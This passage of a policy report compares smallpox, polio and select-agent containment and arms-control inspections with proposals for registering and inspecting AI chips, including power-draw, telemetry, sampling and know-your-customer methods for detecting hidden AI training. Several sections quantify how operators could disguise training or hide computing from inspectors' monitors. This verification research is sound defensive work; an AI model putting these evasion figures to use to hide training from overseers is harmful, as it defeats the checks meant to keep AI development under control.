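In 1976 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked its member states to identify laboratories that held smallpox virus. It then asked those laboratories to destroy or transfer their stocks, according to the Third World Network, a campaign group that cites WHO's own history. In 1978, virus from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected two people, one of whom died.

Arita and Breman (1979), in *Evaluation of smallpox vaccination policy*, counted at least 12 laboratories with the smallpox virus and reported a plan to have no more than four by 1980. That year WHO's member states passed a resolution urging every country to destroy its stocks or send them to one of four designated centers. By the end of 1983 only two centers, in Atlanta and Moscow, held known stocks. Both had been reference laboratories for the eradication campaign and already had the largest collections,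 so most of the virus did not have to be moved. Going from at least 12 laboratories to two still took about four years, whereas the MIRI draft allows 120 days for what could be thousands of clusters.

WHO had neither the authority nor the ability to check what countries did with their smallpox stocks, so it relied on good faith, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate*. But WHO does supervise the two repositories. In October 2014 a WHO advisory committee received reports on both collections, and its scientific subcommittee had approved each project that used live virus. The arrangement therefore licenses both the sites and the uses of the virus.

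A few months earlier, in July 2014, staff clearing a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health had found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, and some of the virus could still grow. The United States had hosted one of the two official repositories for three decades by then, but nobody had known about these vials.

A forgotten chip would matter less than a forgotten vial of virus. Virus multiplies, so a single vial could undo the whole policy. Chips don't multiply, and the MIRI draft deliberately exempts groups of up to 16 H100s. The virus also survived for about 60 years in storage, while an H100 would be obsolete long before then. But the vials show how easily a national search can miss an object that needs no power, staff or maintenance, and switched-off chips in a storeroom would be just as easy to miss.

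Chips are a harder problem than smallpox in two other ways. First, a university that gives up its H100s loses equipment it may use every night, while a laboratory that gave up its smallpox virus after eradication lost a research subject. Second, an escape of smallpox would probably have been noticed because people would have fallen ill, whereas training a prohibited model makes nobody ill. WHO was still receiving reports of suspected smallpox cases in 1985, although CDC, the US public health agency, noted that there were only ten.

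### Poliovirus

Poliovirus is a closer comparison because laboratories and vaccine manufacturers still need it. The wild virus circulates only in Afghanistan and Pakistan, but facilities in many other countries keep stocks. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Key Points About Poliovirus Containment* (2025) gives them three options: destroy the virus, transfer it to an approved facility, or become an approved facility. A facility can become approved only if its national government designates it as performing a critical function, such as vaccine production or research.

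Designated facilities obtain up to three certificates in sequence. The first admits them to the scheme. An interim certificate lets them continue if they broadly meet the standard and have effective precautions where they fall short. The full certificate requires complete compliance. A national authority issues each certificate, and an international commission endorses it.

Facilities had until December 2019 to apply to join the scheme. By the end of 2026, each should hold a full certificate, or an interim one with an agreed date for completing the process. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Country progress towards poliovirus containment certification* (2026) lists progress as of August 3, 2026.

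| Country | Designated facilities | First certificate at most | Interim certificate (some expired) | Full certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| France | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| China | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Russia | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 other countries | 24 | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| **Total** | **70** | **50** | **12** | **10** |

(France and Japan each count one facility twice, so the certificate columns add up to 72.)

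The pace of certification has varied. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (2025) counted two full certificates in September 2025, and the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (2026) counted nine the following March. Only one more facility had qualified by August, which left 60 of the 70 without full certificates. To certify those 60 by the end of the year, the authorities would have had to approve 12 a month. At least 48 facilities had neither a full nor an interim certificate in August.

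The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2026) records that in November 2025 the commission's members thought the scheme would probably miss its 2026 milestones. They expressed "deep concern" about the lack of information from the United States. None of China's seven facilities had even the first certificate, and the Chinese authority could not make progress despite its efforts. Romania had not set up an authority.

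The United States and China, which would run the inspectorate in the MIRI draft, have 29 of the 70 facilities and none of the full certificates. They might behave differently over chips, since each would have a strong reason to watch the other. But an international body that can only urge governments to comply has evidently had little influence on either.

The scheme has done better at reducing the number of sites. In 2018, 102 facilities in 30 countries planned to keep the virus, and by August 2026 that had fallen to 70 facilities in 20 countries. Many owners apparently decided that their stocks were not worth the trouble of certification. Some chip owners would decide the same, especially those with old or idle hardware. But most would want to keep computing, so an authority should expect a larger share of them to apply for approval, and approval has been the slow part of the polio scheme.

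Certification is slow because the standard is demanding and the work is expensive. A chip authority could register sites quickly if it asked only for a declaration and a visit. If it also required every site to resist theft by a foreign state, it might end up like the polio scheme, likely to miss its deadline and with many uncertified facilities. It could not sensibly close them all, because some data centers run hospital systems, just as some polio facilities make vaccine. The interim certificate is useful here, provided that somebody enforces its end date.

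Some of the remaining poliovirus is held by owners who do not know they have it. A freezer of stool, throat or sewage samples may contain poliovirus if the samples were collected when and where the virus was circulating, even if the laboratory studies influenza or diarrhea. Britain's health security agency is again surveying which facilities hold such material, according to *Global polio eradication programme*. The last survey was in 2001 and 2002. Chip owners could similarly fail to realize that a rule covers their hardware. A film studio may regard its GPUs as rendering equipment, but a rule based on computing capacity would cover them if the studio had enough of them.

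The polio rules also make exceptions that a chip law could borrow. Some diagnostic laboratories can hold the virus for less than three months without becoming approved facilities, and a comparable rule could cover dealers who hold chips briefly before resale. Certain weakened strains have temporary waivers. Researchers are developing virus-like particles, which cannot reproduce and should reduce the need for live virus, though not before 2029. Chips with secure on-chip mechanisms could likewise gradually replace those that need a guarded building.

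### Anthrax, Ebola and other "select agents"

The United States regulates a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins called select agents. Its first rules followed a 1995 incident in which a man with ties to a white supremacist group used a fake laboratory letterhead to order plague bacteria. The rules covered only transfers, and from April 1997 they required laboratories to register before shipping or receiving a listed agent.

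In 2001, after letters containing anthrax infected 22 people and killed five, the FBI asked CDC which laboratories had anthrax. Morse, who worked at CDC and had co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules, explains in *Pathogen Security* (2015) that CDC's list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had neither sent nor received anthrax since 1997 had never had to register. Congress closed this gap in 2002 by requiring registration for possession as well. US chip export rules have a similar gap, since they provide more information about new shipments than about hardware already in place.

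Regulators phased in the new rules during 2003. Laboratories that otherwise qualified could keep working while the government processed their applications and the FBI ran background checks on their staff. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) ended the phase-in and rejected requests to let people work under supervision before the FBI had cleared them. A laboratory now needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, that approves its agents, activities, locations and personnel. A laboratory that loses its certificate must immediately stop using the agents, secure them and follow the government's disposal instructions.

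The same rule had to define where one site ends and another begins, as any chip law would. An earlier version limited each certificate to a building or complex with a single mailing address. Universities objected that each campus building may have its own address. The final rule allows one certificate to cover a room, a building or a group of buildings if one responsible official can properly supervise them all. A chip authority could use a similar test for a university with GPUs in three departments.

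Many laboratories have since left the program. Morse reports more than 400 registered facilities at the end of 2012. The Federal Select Agent Program counted 263 registered organizations at the end of 2017, after 15 had withdrawn that year, and 226 in 2023. These totals do not show how much of the decline came from laboratories giving up stocks under regulatory pressure. Laboratories may also leave because funding priorities change or because the government removes strains from its list when it judges them safe.

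The United States has few enough registered pathogen laboratories for supervision to be manageable. In 2015 the Federal Select Agent Program carried out 216 inspections, roughly three for every four registered organizations, and the FBI checked 4,442 people, of whom 16 were ineligible. The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s could cover at most 210,000 clusters, excluding those in China or held by the seven largest owners. Inspecting that many clusters as often as US officials inspected pathogen laboratories would take more than 700 times as many inspections.

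Moving the agents has also gone well. Registered laboratories made 3,412 transfers between 2004 and 2010 and reported no thefts. One shipment was confirmed lost, and the FBI concluded that it had been destroyed at a commercial shipping facility. This is encouraging for a program that would move chips under close tracking, although stolen GPUs are much easier to sell than stolen anthrax.

Select agents have been discovered at unregistered facilities at least 100 times since 2003, according to a government notice cited in a secondary summary, *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a graduate student in Connecticut who got a criminal record after keeping anthrax samples he should have destroyed. Criminal penalties probably improve compliance, but they may also discourage people who find an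 old sample or an undeclared server from reporting it. To avoid this, a chip law could offer an amnesty for prompt reports.

Critics have suggested that many curators destroyed their microbe collections when the rules arrived to avoid registering. Morse replies that the evidence is thin, that some collections were already short of money, and that officials tried to find new homes for unwanted cultures. A chip authority would have an easier task because an H100, unlike a unique strain, can be replaced.

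### What the rules did to research

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known attempt to measure the rules' effect on research. It compares the number of research papers published per million dollars of US funding before and after 2002, and includes *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover, for comparison. Morse gives the averages, and the last column is calculated from them.

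| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in funding per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues summarize this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But funding per paper also rose by half for the unregulated bacterium. If it would have risen as much for the regulated agents without regulation, dividing by 1.5 leaves an increase by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

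Even these smaller figures do not isolate the effect of the rules, because one control organism cannot correct for all the other factors involved. The study did not account for changes in the type of research or for the price of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Universities were also charging more of their researchers' salaries to grants. Funding for research on these agents grew quickly after the 2001 attacks, and papers often appear years after the money arrives.

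Other results were more favorable. The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose, new researchers entered the field, and more institutions took part. Dias and colleagues had expected a few institutions to become gatekeepers, but this did not happen. International collaboration grew for Ebola but shrank for some anthrax research. Anthrax and Ebola researchers also left their field sooner than those who studied *Klebsiella*. Generous funding seems able to keep a field growing under strict rules, at least for a time.

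The fivefold figure should not be applied to computing, because a biologist must enter the secure room to handle a live culture, while most chip users can log in from anywhere once the servers are running. The administrative burdens are more likely to apply. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had paid for required security upgrades out of research funds, and more than 20 percent said the rules affected their collaborations. A university that had to pay for hosting out of its research grants would also have less left for research. Opposition may soften with time, though. In a later survey, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

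For years, regulators applied the same controls to every listed agent, and scientists complained that this hampered work on the less dangerous ones. An executive order in 2010 led officials to require stricter security for 13 agents, including additional barriers and intrusion alarms. The equivalent for chips would be to require less of a hospital with 32 H100s than of a site with 100,000.

### Declared sites in arms control

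The pathogen programs mostly supervise organizations that want to cooperate, whereas arms control treaties have to work between rivals. Scher and colleagues base much of the MIRI draft on these treaties. Their main examples are three agreements under which governments declared sites and admitted inspectors.

Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and diagrams of sites with strategic nuclear arms. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. The treaty also barred long-range missiles from space-launch sites, where inspectors might have confused the two kinds of rocket. Scher and colleagues cite this rule as a model for keeping AI chips apart from other computers. But the governments owned the missiles and could order the armed forces to move them, whereas most AI chips belong to companies, universities and other private owners.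 Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take private chips through eminent domain, which requires compensation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds private industry through national laws, such as a US act of 1998. Its members have declared 97 facilities that produced chemical weapons, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. This is good evidence that governments will declare facilities and let outsiders in. It is weaker evidence about confinement, because the treaty aimed to eliminate the weapons plants, while the MIRI draft would keep chips running for permitted work.

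Nuclear safeguards are the closest precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities, many of which routinely produce electricity or do research under inspection. The agency also advises on designing facilities to make inspections easier and cheaper, which would be worth copying in new data centers. Safeguards can also cover places outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

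Excluding China and the seven largest chip owners, the world had about 3.36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is enough for at most 700 clusters of 4,800 each, so an inspectorate that covered 700 sites, as the IAEA does, could cover every cluster in this group above that size. Covering smaller clusters would require more inspectors or moving the chips into fewer sites.

Earlier negotiators sometimes left out what they could not verify. The 1963 test ban treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for the staged version of Article V, which would start with the largest data centers.

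## What can inspectors at a site establish about how its chips are used?

Inspectors can use existing equipment to establish how many chips a site holds, whether any have been removed, and whether the chips are switched on. Finding out what the chips compute is much harder. Researchers have tried this on single chips, on servers of up to eight chips, and in simulations, but none of these experiments took place during an inspection of a working data center.

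Suppose inspectors visit an approved site with 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers. The operator owns most of the servers, and the rest belong to others, such as the hospital, which has sent its four there.

### From the gate to the racks

Inspectors would first check that the building matches its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities to make sure there are no hidden rooms or pipes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests similar checks at data centers, where a hidden room could hold undeclared chips. Inspectors would also trace the power and network cables entering the building, because they will later rely on measuring what passes through those cables.

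Inspectors count the chips in the server hall and compare their serial numbers with the register. Counting servers is quick, but checking the chips inside means opening the cases. The servers' own software can list the chips, but the operator controls that software. Someone could also move a label from one chip to another, so Baker and colleagues propose identifiers that are hard to forge.

Inspectors can seal the server cases and point cameras at the doors to show that no chips leave or arrive between visits. On the next visit, they check the seals against their records and review the footage on-site. Data centers already use security cameras, and the IAEA has cameras that reveal whether they have been tampered with. A broken seal proves only that somebody opened the case, which technicians must do whenever a part fails. Inspectors would therefore have to attend repairs or recount the chips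 afterward.

Inspectors can most easily check whether a chip is switched off. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an idle A100, the H100's predecessor, drawing between 63 and 96 watts. Eight idle chips would therefore draw at least 500 watts, while an unplugged server draws none. Inspectors can disconnect the power cables, seal the sockets and put a meter on the rack's supply. These steps would suffice for chips that the MIRI draft requires operators to switch off.

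### Accounting for the chips' time

Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" for chips that keep running. The operator logs every job and the chips it used. Inspectors check the log and calculate whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for prohibited training.

The site's chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At half their peak 8-bit speed, they could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 281,000 chip-hours, or 3.9 percent of the total. The inspectors must therefore account for more than 96 percent of the month's computing to rule out a prohibited training run.

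Inspectors can re-run a sample of the logged jobs to check whether they ran as described. Inspectors need measurements from outside the chips to detect unlogged work, because legacy AI chips cannot securely report their own activity.

### Telling training from inference by power draw

A chip's power draw drops briefly each time training updates a model's parameters, because the speed of that step depends mostly on memory. Inference doesn't update parameters, so it lacks these drops. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. Software trained on labeled recordings could then distinguish training, inference and non-AI work.

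Nvidia chips also report readings such as their power draw, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on these readings, taken once a second.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that needs no examples of prohibited work. Kimpson recorded the current that one H200 GPU drew during permitted work, then set an alarm for any current that looked different.

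Inspectors might also measure a whole building's power draw from outside. When thousands of chips train one model, they all calculate and then all exchange results, roughly once a second, so the power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates using a meter to check for this rhythm.

| Experiment | Equipment | Data | Ordinary operation | Operator hides training |
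|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | External sensor on one H200 | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised five-second recordings | 97% accuracy | At least 99% caught for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added test |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings from nine GPU models | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% caught for the hardest disguises |
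| Kimpson | External sensor on one H200 | 23.4 hours | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes caught |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated building meter | Simulated five-minute recordings | At least 96% caught, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of the best-hidden runs caught within a day |

These results are promising, but the tests were easier than a real inspection. Kimpson used a single model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every training recording contained at least one complete update, but updates in a large training run may be more than five seconds apart. The simulation of training is based on published measurements, but the researchers designed the inference part themselves and did not check it against real recordings.

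Rahman and Tajdari offer the best evidence that one method could cover many kinds of old chips. When they trained their classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, it was at least 99 percent accurate on workloads that nobody had tried to disguise. But the results are reliable only if nobody can falsify the chips' readings. A hosting company could use the classifier to check its customers, because they do not control its machines. American inspectors at a Chinese government site could not rely on it without secure hardware, because the operator could alter the readings.

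Disguising the work slows it down. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, it slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In small training experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise against the building meter required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. The extra time and computing would matter to a company racing to train the largest possible model, but they offer less protection under the MIRI draft's low limit. The site's 10,000 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 1.2 days, or in about four days if disguise reduced their speed by 69 percent.

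False alarms also increase with the number of chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labeled about 3 percent of other work as training. If all 10,000 chips were doing permitted work, it would flag about 300 of them at every check. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, the site would have about 1,100 an hour. Kimpson's rate is uncertain because the chip tested was idle for all but half an hour of the test. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for groups of chips flagged at the same time, but nobody has measured how well this would work.

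Kimpson's method also depends on a recording that covers all the permitted work and nothing else. Inspectors would soon notice if they had left out one kind of work, because the monitor would sound an alarm whenever the chip did it. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may classify training as permitted and raise no alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later run some training to test the alarm. They would also need recordings from several days, because a monitor that relied on a recording from a single session flagged 29 percent of permitted inference on other days.

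### How much hidden work could power measurements miss?

Energy use is an imprecise measure of how much a chip has computed, because the energy needed for one operation varies. On the A100, 16-bit operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule each, depending mainly on the numbers being processed. An operator could log a job as if it had used high-energy operations, run it with low-energy ones, and use the energy saved to run something else.

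Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much work could stay hidden this way, as a share of the chip's maximum speed in the declared number format. The table applies their upper bounds to 16-bit operations on H100s, which assumes the same shares hold for the newer chip.

| What inspectors know | Most work that could stay hidden | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time for 32 H100s |
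|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use and the number format of the logged work | 116% | 1 day | 10 months |
| Also the energy cost of the logged work, from re-running it | 34% | 3.4 days | 2.9 years |
| Also that the hidden work resembles tested AI models and the chip was never cold | 5.9% | 20 days | 17 years |

The share can exceed 100 percent because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. Real operators may be unable to reach these worst cases, although in a test the researchers hid work worth 41 percent of the chip's capacity. To lower the bound to 34 percent, inspectors would also need to know the chip's clock speed, which they cannot reliably determine with any available method. Without it, re-running the work gives a bound barely lower than the one in the first row.

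Power accounting is therefore far more useful for the hospital than for the whole site. With 32 chips, even a large measurement error leaves too little computing unaccounted for to complete a prohibited run within a reasonable time, provided the chips cannot be connected to others. With 10,000 chips, even the smallest error in the table leaves enough for a prohibited run every three weeks. Consolidation makes chips easier to count, but if they are pooled, inspectors must measure their use more precisely.

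### Measuring and limiting network traffic

Inspectors can keep small groups of chips separate with the limits on network traffic that Scher and Thiergart propose.

Suppose the only link out of a group of servers carries 10 megabits per second. Language models produce text in word fragments called tokens. At four bytes per token, the link could carry more than 300,000 tokens a second. Sending the gradients for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about 44 hours. A large training run exchanges gradients thousands of times, so these servers' chips could not usefully join one with chips outside the group. If a better training method compressed the gradients a hundredfold, one exchange would take 27 minutes. An authority would have to review its bandwidth limits as such methods improved.

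Such a limit would not suit a site that trains permitted models on thousands of chips. Inspectors there could attach network taps, which copy some of the passing data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that large training runs produce characteristic communication patterns, which equipment such as network switches could measure. Inspectors could also compare the copied data with what the logged jobs should have sent.

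Baker and colleagues expect the most thorough taps to require changes to the hardware that connects the chips, much of which is proprietary. Taps farther from the chips would be easier to install but would miss some traffic. If the operator encrypts the data, inspectors also need the keys to read it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes a tap on the links between the site and the outside world, for sites that answer requests from outside customers. The tap would record hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data that do not reveal its contents. Inspectors could later re-run a request and check whether the result produced the same hash. This would make it harder to send a trained model out over the network unnoticed, but it would not directly stop anyone from training one inside the building. Guards would still have to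 search for storage devices, because someone could carry the model out on a disk.

### Re-running a random sample

If an operator's log shows that a group of chips spent the night answering customers' questions, inspectors can choose some of those questions, run the same model on a separate computer and compare the answers. For training, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors start from one copy and check whether the declared data and code produce the next. Baker and colleagues credit this idea to Jia and colleagues (2021) and Shavit (2023).

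Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the work, as long as the operator can't predict which part. If a fraction *f* of the logged work is false and inspectors check *n* randomly chosen pieces, the chance of finding at least one false piece is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1 percent is false and they check 300 pieces, the result is:

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> = 0.951, or about 95 percent

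| Share of logged work that is false | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.99% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site. If each piece is one hour's work by one chip, the inspectors could repeat 300 of the month's 7.2 million pieces on a single server of eight H100s in 38 hours. Training spread over thousands of chips is harder to divide, and repeating even a short section may require a large computer. The same formula applies to serial numbers. An inspector who reads one a minute could check 300 random chips in five hours, while checking all 10,000 would take 167 hours.

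Repeated inspections make sustained cheating very risky. An operator that used 1 percent of the site's chip-hours for hidden training and logged them as something else would need about four months to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. With 300 independent checks each month, its chance of escaping detection over those four months would be about six in a million.

This calculation assumes that a check always exposes false work. If a check succeeds only half the time, the chance of detection in a month falls from 95 to 78 percent. Sampling also can't reveal work that the operator leaves out of the log, so inspectors must combine it with power or network measurements.

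Even if the operator is honest, rerunning its work may not give identical results, because small rounding differences can change which word a model produces. *DiFR* (2025) gives both runs the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, and measures how far the operator's answer differs from the expected one. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish almost perfectly between the declared model and a version compressed to 4-bit numbers. This is good evidence that inspectors can tell whether the operator used the declared model, but it does not show that they can verify training, where an operator might construct a convincing record of work that never happened. Baker and colleagues say catching such records requires further tests.

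### Is it inference or reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, running a model is part of training it. The model produces many answers, a program scores them, and the developer updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference, and the developer can do it on one group of chips and carry out the updates on another.

The MIRI draft lets people run existing models but limits further training, so inspectors would have to tell the two apart. Sensors on chips generating a model's answers would correctly show inference, and re-running the job would produce matching answers, but neither result would show whether the operator then used the answers to improve a model. Gargiulo and Kulp tested three kinds of training, but not reinforcement learning, which can use answers in this way.

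Inspectors could instead compare the amount of generated text listed in a site's logs with the amount that left the site, since customers' answers are sent out. A much larger amount in the logs would be suspicious, but there might be an innocent explanation. Companies also test models and process their own documents, and some models write long notes before giving a short answer. Inspectors would then have to find the chips that update the model, or examine the code that receives the answers, which operators will be reluctant to show them.

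### Protecting trade secrets and personal data

Inspectors from a rival country could steal a valuable model while checking it. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the host country accompany inspectors throughout their visits, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centers. They also propose simple sensors with a shared design and no internet connection. Each country could take some apart to look for hidden functions.

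Re-running work requires more trust because the inspectors' computer needs the operator's model, code and data. Under one arrangement, the inspectors supply and guard the computer while the operator controls the room around it and checks everything that leaves. The operator could limit the results to a few agreed measurements. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" because each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with it.

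Sensors can also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which outsiders used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and parameters, or parts of users' text. Detailed recordings of power draw may therefore need the same protection as the operator's code. A building meter that takes two readings a second, the minimum rate in the simulation, would presumably reveal much less.

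Repeating the hospital's jobs would also require patient records. The inspectors' computer would therefore have to stay at the site, or at least in the same country, and the law would have to allow the records to be used this way. A slow outside connection and a power meter might be enough for the hospital, unless doctors need to send large scans from another building.

### Sites with many kinds of work

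A site that runs one model for customers is much easier to monitor than one shared by 50 owners. Kimpson's method requires a recording of every permitted kind of work. In the experiment, the alarm was on 99.8 percent of the time that the chip was doing undeclared non-AI work. This is correct if the law requires owners to declare everything, but university researchers who write new programs every week could set off the alarm constantly.

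The regular rhythm that the building meter detects can come from training, but also from large batches of inference or from some programs that have nothing to do with AI. A site may also have permission for small training runs, which the meter alone could not distinguish from prohibited ones. Batteries that smooth out the building's power draw could hide the rhythm, and operators may install them simply to help the electricity grid. Inspectors could respond by placing the meter between the batteries and the chips.

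Operators could make inspection easier by dividing the site. One hall could contain only servers that handle customer requests, and be closely monitored for training. University and hospital servers could be kept in small groups with slow connections between them, so inspectors would not need to identify every program. Owners would lose some flexibility, because a researcher could no longer borrow a neighbor's idle chips for a large job.

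### Inspectors, staff and field trials

The number of inspectors needed depends mainly on whether they stay at each site or make periodic visits. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and illness. If the United States and China each kept one inspector at every site, they would together need about ten people per site, or 7,000 for 700 sites. If two-person teams visited each site four times a year and each team made 135 visits a year, 42 inspectors could cover all 700 sites.

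Sensors might make it unnecessary to keep inspectors permanently on site, but somebody would have to investigate the alarms. If the site with 10,000 chips had 1,100 false alarms an hour and each took ten minutes to investigate, it would need more than 180 inspectors on duty at once. Using fewer sensors would reduce the work but make the results less precise. Baker and colleagues suggest that one sensor per rack might be enough if an authority can accept larger errors, whereas one for every data center AI chip would mean making and installing millions.

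Inspectors can also interview a site's staff. Baker and colleagues think that interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers could start sooner than most technical methods. Large projects have many potential witnesses. Meta, for example, named 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models. But a university cluster may have only one administrator, and a government determined to cheat could use a small group of loyal staff. Automation may also reduce the number of people who know what a site is doing.

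Most technical methods are not ready for inspections that a treaty depends on. Scher and Thiergart expect the vast majority of the methods they reviewed to need years of research, and Baker and colleagues think that, without substantial progress, operators could probably get around the technical layers. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test their building meter on real training runs across many chips but do not yet have the equipment. A government could help by opening a public research cluster to such trials. One team would run permitted work and occasionally hide training in it, and a second team would try to detect the training using only the log and the measurements.

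## Can a cloud provider know who is using its chips and for what?

A cloud provider knows who pays for its chips, how many a customer rents and for how long. It usually does not know what the customer is computing, and when the customer is a reseller, it may not know who is using the chips. Under the vetted-provider arrangement, an authority would rely on the provider to notice a prohibited user, so these gaps would limit what the authority could enforce.

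### Why make the provider responsible?

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) borrowed the idea of customer checks from banking. At the time, US cloud companies weren't required to verify who was renting advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim's main argument is that a government can't recall an exported chip, but a provider can cut off access to a rented one at any moment. They saw little danger in a Chinese company renting a few advanced chips, because the provider could track how many it rented. But chips shipped to China in small numbers could end up in a large cluster that no American could observe.

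*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes a larger role for providers. A provider would protect customers' models from theft, keep records, verify what customers do, and cut off those who break the rules. It would normally share the records only if it found a violation or the government had legal grounds to ask for them, though regulators could demand reports of large training runs. Technology companies that use their own chips would have the same duties, since otherwise some of the largest developers would escape the checks.

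### What does the provider see?

A provider can learn a good deal from its contracts, bills and network equipment without reading customers' data.

| Question | What the provider has | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Company name, address and tax number | A front company may stand in for the real user |
| Who pays? | Bank details and past payments | An agent may pay on someone's behalf |
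| How much computing? | Chip type, number and hours | The customer may rent elsewhere too |
| How are the chips connected? | The type of cluster and the amount of traffic | Training and inference can both need large clusters |
| What is the work for? | The customer's statement | The provider normally can't read the code or data |
| Who uses a reseller's service? | The reseller's answers | The reseller may not know, or may lie |

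A cloud provider can calculate an upper limit on a customer's computing from the bill alone, without knowing whether the chips were busy. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days has 720,000 chip-hours, enough for about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at half the chips' peak 8-bit speed.

Providers could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*. The experiments with power sensors and chip readings partly support this, at least for customers who do not disguise their work. But a provider cannot learn the purpose of training just by recognizing it, because training a language model for a bank could produce the same bills and traffic as training one for an army.

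A provider can also check whether a customer's stated purpose fits the customer's business. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the example of a biology laboratory with unusually high demand for computing. They rate the check's effectiveness as low because a determined buyer could set up or acquire a company whose business would explain the demand.

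### A check, step by step

Suppose a company in Singapore asks to rent 1,000 H100s. A provider following Egan and Heim's proposal would take roughly these steps:

1. It collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors, and compares them with government registers.
2. It identifies the people who ultimately control the company or own at least 25 percent of it, and records their nationalities and identity documents. Five investors with 20 percent each would fall below the ownership test, so the provider also has to ask who makes the decisions.
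3. It asks what the chips are for and whether the company will rent them to others. If so, it asks about those users as well.
4. It adds up the chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of a threshold for total computing.
5. It reports high-risk customers to the government. Signs of risk include a name on a sanctions list, funding from an unclear source, or large data transfers to a country of concern.
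6. If the customer reaches the threshold before the checks are complete, the provider ends its access. It keeps a record of refusals as well as approvals.

Egan and Heim wanted to set the threshold at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which in 2023 would have covered only a handful of models. A lower threshold would leave less time. At the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the Singapore company would receive its first warning in less than six days and reach the threshold in less than 12. The provider would need to finish the ownership check before switching on the chips. This should be possible for most large orders, since customers usually negotiate them with a sales team in advance.

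Avellar and Grunewald write that chip exporters' current checks mostly consist of collecting documents. For risky sales, they propose software that searches corporate filings for hidden links to restricted companies. They rate these enhanced checks as moderately effective. The software can only find links that are in its database, and a check before the sale can't show what happens afterward.

### One buyer, five providers

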